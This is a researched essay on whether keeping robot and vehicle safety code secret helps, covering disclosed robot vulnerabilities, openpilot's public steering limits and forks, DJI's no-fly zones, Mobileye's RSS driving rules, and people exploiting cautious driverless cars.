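### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

All three teams told the makers before publishing, as coordinated vulnerability disclosure requires. The maker should also tell customers which repaired version to install, and the finder should give customers time to update. Finders often set a deadline for publishing, because otherwise a maker could keep a flaw secret forever by not answering. The deadline is a matter of custom, though European law is adding requirements that makers report some flaws.

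In a statement printed in Evertiq's *As a kid, I wanted a robot*, the researchers say they reported the flaws to ABB in late 2016 and that ABB fixed them immediately. In its advisory, ABB (2016) listed the repaired versions, thanked the researchers by name and said it had received no reports of attacks using the flaws. It could not fully repair one flaw in an older line of its software, so it advised customers to use firewalls and keep unauthorised people away from the controllers. The researchers published their paper in May 2017, about six months after the advisory.

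Owners may see little need to install such repairs. When Quarta and colleagues asked robot users whether an attack on a robot was a realistic threat, only 8 of the 17 who answered said yes. The survey was small, and more than half of the respondents worked in universities, so factory owners may well see the risk differently.

IOActive told the makers about the flaws in January 2017 and published a first report a month or two later that left out the attack techniques. This warned owners while giving the makers more time to fix the flaws. According to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, Rethink Robotics appeared to have fixed the main problems by February, although the researchers had not tested the new version. SoftBank, which makes the Nao robot that Vanderelst and Winfield used, promised fixes but had released none by August.

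Universal Robots had fixed none of the reported flaws in its May version. IOActive published the technical details on 22 August anyway, which helped attackers before owners had a fix to install. A general warning would have told owners nearly as much, but IOActive had already issued one and the robot arms had still not been fixed.

The researchers who found the Unitree flaws had even less success in private. They contacted the company as early as May 2025, but it stopped responding in July, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. They published their findings on 20 September, while the flaws were still in the firmware. Six days later, the group AHA!, which issues entries in the public catalogue of flaws, released a formal advisory, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the repairs and would send them out soon, according to Deep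 News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025).

| Maker | Told | Repair | Time from report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | Late 2016 | Available by 11 November 2016, one flaw only partly fixed | Probably weeks |
| Rethink Robotics | January 2017 | Apparently released in February 2017 | About a month |
| Universal Robots | January 2017 | None by 22 August 2017 | Still waiting after about seven months |
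| SoftBank | January 2017 | Promised, none by 22 August 2017 | Still waiting after about seven months |
| Unitree | May 2025 | Mostly complete on 29 September 2025, not yet sent out | At least four months |

All five makers sold largely closed products, yet they took anywhere from weeks to more than half a year to repair the flaws. The speed of repair evidently depended less on whether the code was closed than on whether somebody at the company took the report seriously.

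Publicity may have hurried Unitree, which announced its repairs nine days after the researchers went public. This would fit Anderson's experience with software vendors, but the company could also have been working on the repairs for months without telling anyone.

Unitree handled a report much better in 2026. The researcher Laflamme found that its cloud service did not properly check who owned a G1 humanoid, and the company fixed this in about two months. It paid $5,000 for this and a related discovery, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The fix was easier to deliver than the one in 2025 because Unitree could change its own service without waiting for owners to update their robots.

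### How much the secrecy cost the researchers

The ABB robot, with its cage, cabling and installation, cost about $75,000. Almost none of that expense was due to ABB's secrecy, because an attacker who had the source code would still want a robot to test an attack on. A used arm with the same type of controller cost about $25,000 to $35,500, and ABB's simulator shared most of its code with the real controller, so an attacker could do much of the work without buying an arm.

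Secrecy added the work of figuring out what the compiled software did. Quarta and colleagues don't report how many hours this took. They think manufacturers can make it harder, especially for casual attackers, by removing the debugging information that had helped in their own analysis.

The ABB study arguably tested only a weak form of secrecy, because ABB offered the controller's software as a free download and the researchers learned most of what they needed from public documentation. Two other makers, Kuka and Comau, gave their software only to customers, so an attacker would first have to steal a copy or get brief access to a controller.

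But the extra cost may deter researchers more than attackers. Quarta and colleagues assume that money would not constrain an attacker working for a government. A university laboratory has a limited budget and must follow safety regulations. The team could not run experiments that might have broken the arm, so it asked a technician to judge the likely result of the most destructive attack. AI systems that can analyse compiled programs may since have reduced the work for both researchers and attackers.

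ABB scrambled certain safety-critical configuration files, but anyone with the software could work out how to unscramble and change them. Quarta and colleagues warn that such measures create a false sense of security, and they recommend signing the files instead.

Closed code also seems to have let simple mistakes survive. Quarta and colleagues found textbook errors in an ABB robot controller, one of the most widely used, and concluded that the company had not run even basic automated checks. An outside reader of the source code might have caught these errors years earlier, as Hall and colleagues' argument about secrecy and criticism implies. But the public reference code for OpenMind's blockchain standard also had elementary mistakes.

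### Flaws that leave no record

These cases show that outsiders can find serious flaws in closed code, but not how often secrecy prevents this. Undiscovered flaws leave no record, and researchers who spend months on a closed robot and find nothing are unlikely to publish a paper about it.

Some failures of secrecy also go unreported, because an attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep quiet about it. Lucas Apa of IOActive told Fortune that if his team knew about the flaws, "chances are that we're not the only ones". ABB had heard of no attacks, but an attack on a factory arm can be hard to notice. In one of Quarta and colleagues' demonstrations, the altered arm strayed from its path by less than 2 mm. That could be enough to ruin a part, and a factory might well blame wear or poor calibration.

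Suppose outsiders report 20 flaws in an open robot program and 5 in a closed one of the same size. The closed program may have fewer flaws, or it may have just as many but fewer people looking for them. Attackers might also know about 10 unreported flaws in either program. The published counts would be the same in all these cases, but the risk to someone standing beside the robot would be very different.

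Later discoveries show that flaws can remain after a well-handled disclosure. In May 2024, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) relayed ABB's warning of further flaws in several versions of RobotWare 6, a software line ABB had already repaired in 2016. Some of these flaws may have been there for years. If so, either secrecy kept attackers from finding them or attackers found them and told nobody, and the public record cannot show which.

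### What a comparison with open robots would need

A fair test would give the same robot program to two groups of equally skilled testers for the same number of hours. One group would get the source code and the other only the compiled version. Comparing how long each group took to find a typical flaw would measure $\lambda$ in Anderson's model. To avoid the selection problem, the researchers would have to choose the programs in advance and publish the results even if the testers found nothing.

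A second study would have to track flaws after someone reports them, recording how long open projects and closed makers take to release a repair and what share of robots have it installed a year later. Even if a maker knew how much secrecy slows an attacker, it would need these figures to judge how much outside readers speed up repairs.

The closest existing study, Maggi and Pogliani's *Rogue Automation*, is less controlled. It examined programming environments from eight robot makers. It found flaws in both closed ABB software and ROS-Industrial, a factory version of the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), according to Insurance Journal's *Increasingly Popular Industrial Robots Are Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks, Report Warns* (2020). The findings confirm that both kinds of software have flaws, but they give little evidence about which approach is safer because the programs do different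 jobs.

Many robots are also neither fully open nor fully closed. Rethink's robots used ROS, which IOActive counted among their weaknesses because it had known flaws. UBTech, whose robots IOActive also tested, described its Alpha 2 as an open-source platform. Computer Weekly's *Industrial robots a security risk, warns IOActive* reports that UBTech said it had dealt with every concern it could address without limiting what developers can program. Some of the access that worried IOActive may therefore have been deliberate. Even Unitree's firmware derives from a codebase called MIT Cheetah, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. A useful comparison would need to classify each part of a robot's software separately.

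Open code doesn't guarantee quick repairs either. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes ROS developers as reluctant to fix known flaws, possibly because the repair would require changes to every version of the software. It also describes a commercial transport robot whose safety stop could be disabled by outsiders, partly because nobody had changed the default passwords. The maker acknowledged and fixed the problem. Unlike a company's repair to its own robot, a change to ROS needs agreement and work from many separate developers.

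## openpilot's open safety code and DJI's closed flight limits

An owner who wants to remove a robot's safety limit already has the robot at home, and the people the limit protects may be strangers, such as other drivers or the crew of a landing plane. Two companies have dealt with such owners in nearly opposite ways. comma.ai sells a device that steers ordinary cars, and it publishes the code that limits how hard the device may steer. The Chinese drone maker DJI published a map of where its drones would not fly, but kept the software that enforced those limits closed.

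### A small program that checks a large one

comma.ai's software, openpilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front while the driver watches the road. It works with more than 250 makes and models, according to the introductory page for openpilot. It controls the car by sending the kind of electronic messages that the car's own lane-keeping and cruise control systems use.

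The driving software is large and includes a neural network. Between it and the car is the panda, a small circuit board with its own processor, which runs a separate safety program. The company describes this program in a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, and in the guide to *opendbc*, the code library that now contains it. It works in four steps:

1. After start-up, the panda sends nothing to the car until the driving software selects the safety settings for that model.
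2. When the driver switches on cruise control, the program starts letting steering and speed commands through.
3. It blocks any command that exceeds the limits for that model.
4. When the driver brakes or cancels cruise control, it blocks the commands again.

These limits follow from two requirements on comma.ai's safety page. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Unlike the formal rules some firms have published for automated driving, the limits don't cover how the car should behave around other traffic.

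For the second requirement, the page gives a figure of 0.9 s for the car to move 1 m sideways at the strongest steering the limits allow. If the sideways acceleration were constant, at about 2.5 m/s² (a quarter of gravity), a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane would cover the 0.85 m to the line in about 0.83 s. An alert driver could probably have started to correct the steering by then, but a driver who has stopped paying attention would not have, since such a driver can take tens of seconds to understand what is happening on the road, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article on driver assistance.

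The steering limit therefore protects people only if the driver is watching, and openpilot has a camera that checks this. But the driver monitoring code is in the large driving program, not the small safety program. The blog post claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else on the main device, and invites owners to change all of that as they like. It then asks them to leave the driver monitoring alone. The claim holds for the brake pedal and the steering limits, which the panda enforces by itself, but not for the driver's attention, because the panda can't detect where the driver is looking.

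The post also argues that doing nothing is always safe in a system like this, because the driver must never rely on the car to act. This too holds only if the driver is paying attention, because someone must be ready to turn the wheel if the software stops steering in a bend.

### Tests that anyone can run

*opendbc* is open source under the MIT licence. The library includes tests for each supported car variant, and comma.ai requires these tests to run every line of the safety program. Another check looks for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing reliable code, and a separate test confirms that this check works. Outsiders can run all of these on their own computers, but they cannot repeat the tests in real cars that comma.ai says it performs before each release.

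A test can run every line of a program without showing that the numbers in it are right. In 2022, openpilot's steering limit for one generation of Subaru was 2047, in the units of the car's steering messages. Developers judged this too high and cut it to 1100, then 1000. A contributor recorded Subaru's own system on a 2020 Outback and found that it went up to 1400. openpilot's limit had gone from 46% above that figure to 29% below it. In *Subaru: Increase Global Gen 2 steering torque*, the contributor argued that the lower limits left the car unable to handle basic highway curves.

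A limit that is too low can be dangerous as well as annoying, because the car may drift wide in a bend that the driver expects it to take. Subaru's figure comes from one car and may not be right for openpilot, which may steer at different moments, but the developers could check it. The contributor, like many owners, wanted a looser limit. Because the number was public, the contributor could argue for a better one instead of just deleting it.

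*Honda: Nidec COMPUTER_BRAKE_ALT safety*, another contribution, fixed an error in the checks themselves. Two Honda hybrids use a different brake message from other Hondas, so a safety program that watches for the usual message would miss their brake commands. The contribution added a setting for the two models, corrected the code that checks messages to and from the car, and added tests. Most support for new cars comes from the community, according to *opendbc*, but comma.ai does the final safety checks and decides what goes into the official version.

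Public code also lets people study how the project works. In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Fontana (2021) set out to use openpilot's history of changes to find its main contributors and see how they tested each part.

### What comma.ai can do about weakened versions

The design of openpilot lets people both read and change its code. Anyone can make a modified copy, known as a fork, and offer it to other drivers. An owner can also build a version of the safety program with settings that comma.ai disables in its official releases.

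comma.ai tells people who make forks not to disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and braking. They may change the safety program itself, but the fork must then keep the full set of tests and pass them all, and it can't use the openpilot trademark. This applies even to a fork that makes the limits stricter. If a fork breaks the policy, comma.ai bans both its developers and its users from the company's servers.

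Some developers cooperate with comma.ai. sunnypilot, a large fork, follows comma.ai's policy in its official versions and also bans violators from its own channels. Its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* rules out, among other things, software that keeps controlling the car's speed after the driver presses the brake, or that automatically resumes control when the driver releases the brake.

Others continue without comma.ai's approval. The developer of Apilot, a fork with instructions in Korean, says that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring and convenience features. The developer warns users that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data, and that they are responsible for any accidents. Apilot still remained available to download.

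A banned owner loses only comma.ai's online services, and the modified software keeps steering the car. Bans also give owners of weakened versions a reason to stay offline, so the company probably receives the least data from the cars it should worry about most. comma.ai describes openpilot as "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and makes users responsible for obeying the law. These terms may protect the company in court, but they do little to protect a cyclist from a car with weakened driver monitoring.

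### DJI's public map and closed software

Geofencing keeps a drone out of certain areas by comparing its position, found by satellite, with a list of zones. DJI introduced its system in 2013. DroneDeploy's *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a guide for users of a mapping service, lists four types of zone: restricted, authorization, enhanced warning and warning. The drone would not fly in a restricted zone unless DJI approved an application, while in a warning zone the pilot only saw a message.

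Pilots could look up the zones on DJI's map before a flight, as Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* explains. An airport manager could also check whether the map covered the runway. Publishing the map gave an adversary very little information, because the locations of airports and government buildings are already widely known.

The map also let people notice mistakes. DJI had drawn its airport zones from an international template, which didn't always match the official American data. In Europe, some pilots stood outside every official restricted zone and still couldn't take off, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*. Unlike the Subaru contributor, these pilots couldn't propose a correction to the code and show that it passed the tests. They also couldn't read the program that compared the drone's position with the map.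 To check whether the program worked at a particular airport, an outsider would have had to try flying there.

DJI's flight limits were never fully compulsory. In January 2015, after a drone crashed on the White House grounds, DJI prepared an update that would block flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) reported that owners of most DJI drones could refuse the update and would miss only later features. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but Fortune reported that the bill had stalled by November.

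IT之家's *盗版 DJI RedFly App 网上叫卖* reports that some owners removed the limits with unofficial software. Keeping the code closed makes such software harder to write, but once one person has written it, everyone else can install it without understanding how it works.

### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI itself made the largest removal of its flight limits. DJI (2025) announced that, from 13 January 2025, its apps would replace the company's own zones in the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the former restricted zones would become enhanced warning zones. The app would still warn a pilot near an airport but would no longer stop the drone.

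DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible and had not made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years, preferring measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. In an interview, DJI also pointed out that a Cessna doesn't restrict where its pilot can fly either, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025).

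The old system also caused delays. A pilot could get immediate permission from the FAA's automated service and then have to wait for someone at DJI to review a separate application. DJI called such delays unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. This is probably its best argument, because only DJI could unlock the drones and a slow answer could hold up a rescue. The Verge, which interviewed two DJI officials, noted that dropping the reviews would also save the company some staffing costs.

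Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he worried about pilots who know little about airspace rules. DJI had said that Remote ID made geofencing less necessary, but Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reported that owners of drones under 250 g can switch Remote ID off, so it may not be working for the lightest drones.

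Days earlier, a small DJI drone had damaged a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of action for a time. The collision happened while the old system was still in place, so it shows that the system could fail to keep a drone away from a firefighting plane. It doesn't show that removing the zones was a mistake.

DJI replied that similar changes in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but neither DJI nor Schulman, in his post, gave any figures. The European rollout could have supplied some, because countries got the change at different times. Belgium, Germany and France were among the first, in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and others in January 2025. Someone could compare reports of drones near airports in the early and late countries.

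DJI also claimed that its system had always been for education, not enforcement. This is hard to accept, since a drone that won't take off without a licence from its manufacturer is enforcing a rule, and DJI itself wrote that the update "gives back control to operators".

### DJI's limits in 2026

On 17 November 2025, DJI began replacing the remaining no-fly zones in its international markets with warnings, and it planned to close its zone-unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025). The announcement does not seem to cover China, where, according to IT之家, an unmodified drone would not take off in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou.

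Since January 2026, DJI drones with an official class mark have used only the zones published by national authorities in the European Union. This is better for public inspection because the map in the drone now comes from the body that makes the rule, and pilots no longer have to reconcile two versions. However, Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let* warns Czech pilots that a flight can still be illegal even if the drone is able to take off, because some restrictions depend on the height or time of the flight.

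The US debate over DJI drones has shifted from where they may fly to whether people may buy them. In 2025 the government announced a ban on Chinese-made drones, and Techdirt criticises the ban as protectionism without hard evidence of a security risk. The Federal Communications Commission has since proposed withdrawing models it had already approved, according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*.

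DJI responded to the security concerns by hiring OnDefend, an American security company, which tested two models for five months. OnDefend failed in every attempt to alter the remote controllers' software and found no critical, high or medium risks, according to results DJI published in May 2026 (DJI, 2026). The result is more credible because OnDefend bought the consumer drones in ordinary shops without telling DJI, but DJI commissioned the work and announced the findings. If the result is right, DJI can now make a drone that is hard for its owner to modify, though outside China it has largely stopped using that ability to enforce no-fly zones.

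### What secrecy achieved against owners

| | openpilot | DJI before the change to warnings |
|---|---|---|
| What anyone could read | Limits, code and most tests | The zones |
| Who could correct a mistake | Anyone could propose a change, and comma.ai decided | DJI |
| How an owner could escape a limit | Edit the code or install a fork | Apply to DJI or install unofficial software |
| What the company could do about it | Withhold its name and online services | Refuse the application and warn against the software |

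Both companies' limits protect people from careless owners because they apply by default. Someone who buys a drone without knowing the airspace rules will leave the settings alone whether or not the code is public. A determined owner can find a workaround for either product. Secrecy helps only against owners who would edit open code to remove a limit but won't look for unofficial software that removes it. This group may be small, since installing somebody else's software takes less skill than editing a safety program.

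Secrecy also made DJI's own conduct harder to check. DJI announced the 2025 change, but if it had programmed its drones to ignore one zone, the public map would have looked the same. comma.ai can also loosen a limit, but anyone who reads its code can see the new value and keep offering the older version.

### Open robot software and weapons

A separate worry about publishing robot software is that people will use it to build weapons. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) point out that Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, an open-source flight control program, in drones that crash into their targets. Nuclear and biological weapons are out of reach for most people, but Righetti and Boulanin argue that any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts.

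The danger of publishing robotics material depends on how much more work someone would need to do to misuse it. A theoretical paper needs a lot of engineering before it can hurt anyone, while a finished flight control program is nearly ready to use. Righetti and Boulanin think closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging. They suggest partial restrictions, such as releasing a project in stages, removing problematic details or giving access only to trusted users. They also want robotics courses to cover misuse, researchers to assess risks before publishing, and the field to agree on uses it will not accept.

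Their argument is about publishing capabilities, and little of it applies to publishing limits. Betaflight gives a weapon builder software that can fly a drone, while DJI's map only showed where DJI's drones would not fly. A builder who writes the control software can leave those limits out without having read them.

Safety rules and control software are harder to separate when they share code. *opendbc* contains the safety program alongside software that operates a car's steering, accelerator and brakes, including an example that lets someone drive with a joystick. The safety program alone reveals something about control, because it must include the format of steering commands to check them. comma.ai could publish only the limits, but then outsiders couldn't run the tests or find an error like the one in the Honda code.

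The argument applies more directly to limits that exist to prevent misuse. Righetti and Boulanin include geofencing and protection against tampering in their list of safeguards. A weapon builder can delete a geofence from open-source flight software and compile the rest, but can also avoid a closed geofence by using different software. Righetti and Boulanin mention armed groups in the Middle East that have used commercial drones and open-source programs to get round no-fly zones. These groups benefited from software that could fly a drone, and they would still have had it if DJI's enforcement code were hidden.

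Righetti and Boulanin also suggest licences that forbid harmful uses, so that developers could refuse updates to people who break the terms. comma.ai's bans work similarly, and Apilot shows that users can easily do without the updates. Such licences wouldn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which doesn't allow restrictions on what people use the software for.

In an article for IEEE Spectrum, the same authors propose that certain code repositories ask users to identify themselves and state their purpose. That might be reasonable for a program that guides a drone to a target. But if DJI had put its map of no-fly zones behind such a check, the check would mainly have inconvenienced pilots who were trying to stay out of those zones.

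## Published driving rules and people who exploit cautious cars

openpilot's public limits restrict how hard a car may steer, but they don't cover how it should behave around other traffic. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published rules for that in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into formulas. In plain words, a car must not run into the one in front or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, it must take care where it can't see far, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

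The team preferred formulas, which anyone can check at a desk, because proving safety through test mileage is impractical. A human driver's chance of a fatal accident is about one in a million per hour. To show by driving alone that a robot car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction for logicians and software scientists, Hasuo (2022) points out that this aim would also give manufacturers a clear limit to their liability, so Mobileye had a commercial reason to want others to accept its rules.

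### The minimum following distance

The formula for the first rule assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind happens to be accelerating, takes a moment to respond and then brakes less sharply. The distance it needs is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a$ during that time and then brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$.

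Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s².

1. In half a second the rear car covers 10 m, plus 0.4 m because it is accelerating.
2. It is now doing 21.5 m/s. A car that brakes steadily at a rate $b$ from a speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops, so the rear car needs another 57.8 m.
3. The front car stops in 25 m.
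4. The rear car therefore has to start at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m behind.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because the front car brakes harder. Once their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

The required distance depends heavily on the parameter values. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 24 m. If it has to allow for a front car that can stop instantly, the distance rises to 68 m. Hasuo quotes a set of values from another paper that gives 34 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. Until someone sets them, or a maker discloses its own, outsiders can check the reasoning but not whether a particular car follows it.

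Checking the reasoning is still useful, because the paper contains at least one apparent slip. It applies the same method to pedestrians, assuming a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². It correctly calculates that a person standing in the street could move 50 cm before stopping. For somebody running at 10 km/h, it gives roughly 15 m, but its own values give about 5 m. The distance affects who is to blame, because a car that enters the runner's path from further away is not responsible if the runner fails to stop and hits it.

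### What outsiders did with the formula

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, translated the rules for two cars in one lane into the language of KeYmaera X, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last. They proved that the cars never collide if they obey the rules. They also proved that the distance the rules require is the smallest safe distance, because at any shorter distance the cars would crash in the worst case. Both results also hold for cars driving towards each other, but they left sideways movement for later. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presented a framework for similar proofs at intersections, where distances measured along a single lane are not enough. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) made the same point about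 roundabouts.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the formula misses, in which the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car in the example above brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a gap of zero, so the cars could drive bumper to bumper. But the rear car gains 0.9 m on the braking front car while it is still reacting, and another 1.5 m before their speeds match. It therefore needs a gap of about 2.4 m, even though it would come to rest well behind the front car. The original proof states its assumption that the front car brakes harder, which Hasuo calls crucial, but a programmer who copied only the formula could easily overlook it.

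Koopman and colleagues also object more broadly that the quality of the front car's brakes and tyres is unknown, and that even the rear car's own are uncertain because they may be hot, wet or worn. Ice, slopes and bends also change the distance the rear car needs. If it could brake at only 2 m/s², that distance would rise from 43 m to 101 m. A car that always allowed for an icy hill would be safe, but hardly anyone would want to use it. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own values, so that the car needs to be very cautious only where conditions are bad.

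This criticism came partly from inside Intel, which owned Mobileye. Jack Weast worked there, and the paper was part of a joint project to validate RSS externally. Weast then led the group that wrote IEEE 2846, a public standard which started from RSS, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. About 30 organisations had one vote each and also drew on other research, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

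The 2022 standard sets the minimum assumptions a car's safety model must make about what other road users might reasonably do. It seems not to specify numerical values, since a companion document explains how to find suitable ones. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, following the companion document does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The same page offers the standard for sale, so anyone who pays can inspect it. IEEE has since approved an amendment, dated 2025.

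The choice of values is partly a social question. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical analysis of RSS, says the model draws a line between assertive driving, which a society accepts, and aggressive driving, which it doesn't. People need to see where a maker has put that line before they can argue about where it should be.

Someone looking for weaknesses can use the formula too. *ScenePilot* (2026) adapts it for testing, to find traffic situations that a car could physically survive but that a given driving program fails to handle. An adversary could run the same search, but would need a copy of the driving program, and the formula doesn't provide one.

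### What a driver gains by cutting in

Drivers in the next lane can also exploit the 43 m gap. A car 4.5 m long that moves into the middle of it has about 19 m in front and 19 m behind. Under RSS, a driver who does this recklessly is at fault, but the last of the five rules requires the robot to prevent the accident if it can. The robot also has to restore a safe distance, so it brakes and the driver who cut in keeps the place.

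The risk to that driver is small. If the robot can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, it needs only about 14 m, so the 19 m behind the new car is enough even in the worst case. Real-world evidence from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, supports this. Its cars had 91% fewer crashes in which they hit another vehicle from behind than human drivers did, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study described in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

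Each such driver delays the robot's passengers very little. The robot could slow by 2 m/s for 12 seconds to reopen the missing 24 m. This would delay its passengers by 1.2 seconds, so ten such drivers would delay them by 12 seconds. The delay would become serious only in dense traffic, where a new car might fill the gap each time the robot reopened it.

A driver learns hardly anything from the formula that they can't see through the windscreen. A gap of 43 m at this speed is just over two seconds, and drivers move into gaps like that every day. They may learn from experience that the car behind them always makes room, and they can take advantage of that without knowing its response time.

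Testers can also measure this caution from outside. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in 108 cut-ins, and it had no collisions. Of these runs, 98 earned the most cautious of five grades when judged by how close in time the cars came to colliding, but only 20 did when judged by the smallest gap between the cars. Testers can therefore tell from behaviour alone that a program avoids crashes in such tests, but how cautious it looks depends on what they measure.

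### Pedestrians and the game of chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thought pedestrians would benefit more from cautious cars than other drivers would. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), he treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two people head for a collision and the one who gives way loses.

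Today the pedestrian usually gives way, even with the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. A simple version of the choice shows how much depends on that doubt. Suppose crossing now saves the pedestrian time worth $t$, a collision would cost $C$, and the car fails to stop with probability $p$. Stepping out pays only if

$$t>pC$$

If being hit is a million times worse than a short wait, the pedestrian should step out only when the chance that the car won't stop is below one in a million. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much, but they might trust a self-driving car that always obeys the law and has no drunk or distracted driver. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian therefore crosses and the self-driving car yields. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he expects people to cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room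 to brake.

According to a summary from UC Santa Cruz, he thought this could make city streets much better places to walk, but might also slow the spread of self-driving cars because pedestrians would keep delaying them.

Millard-Ball based his argument on a model, not on observation, and had not tried stepping in front of a self-driving car himself. He joked to UC Santa Cruz that he wanted to but always noticed the cars too late. Pedestrians do have to recognise that a car is driverless before they can exploit its caution, and a human driver in the next lane may not stop even if the robot does.

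Millard-Ball's pedestrian would like to know when a car must brake, and RSS gives almost exactly that in a formula. If somebody steps into the road while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake, even if the pedestrian has a red light. With the values used above, a car doing 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs about 22 m to stop. But if the pedestrian steps out closer than that and the car has priority, RSS does not hold the car responsible for hitting them. A reader who learned only that the car must brake could be worse off than someone who had never heard of RSS.

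Pedestrians did not gain this advantage from publication, however. Millard-Ball's article was already in the news in October 2016, ten months before Mobileye released its paper. According to The Register's (2016) summary of the article, pedestrians know that automated cars will defer to them, or will find out when they encounter one.

Keeping the yielding rule secret would only temporarily restore pedestrians' doubt about whether a car will stop. A car that has to stop for people reveals the rule every time it stops, and thousands of people may see it stop in a week. To keep pedestrians uncertain, the maker would need cars that sometimes didn't stop, and no responsible maker could accept that.

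### Traffic cones in San Francisco

People can quickly learn how a car behaves without reading its rules. In 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless taxi from Waymo or General Motors' Cruise. The group demonstrated the method in a TikTok video (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

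Stopping a driverless car with a traffic cone took no technical skill. The car would turn on its flashing lights and stay where it was until somebody removed the cone. Mission Local followed four members of the group on bicycles one Saturday in July, their fourth such night in a week. They met at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car at 10:40. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, the group was responsible for dozens of these incidents within a few months.

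NPR, the American public broadcaster that produced the report, asked both companies why the cones worked, and neither answered. Their silence did not protect the cars, because the activists only needed to know that a cone would stop one. In terms of Swire's model, the activists could try as often as they liked, learned from every attempt, and shared what they learned publicly in one video.

The silence made the problem harder for everyone else to study. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, investigated why self-driving cars stop for harmless objects. He worked from open-source material, so his findings don't apply specifically to Waymo or Cruise. He found that ordinary things on the road could cause dangerous driving, partly because programmers had made the software as conservative as possible.

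The group was protesting to make a political point, so its actions don't show how ordinary people treat robotaxis. Crash reports give a broader but incomplete view. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one crash looked deliberate. An SUV cut in front of a Waymo and, when the Waymo stopped, reversed into it twice.

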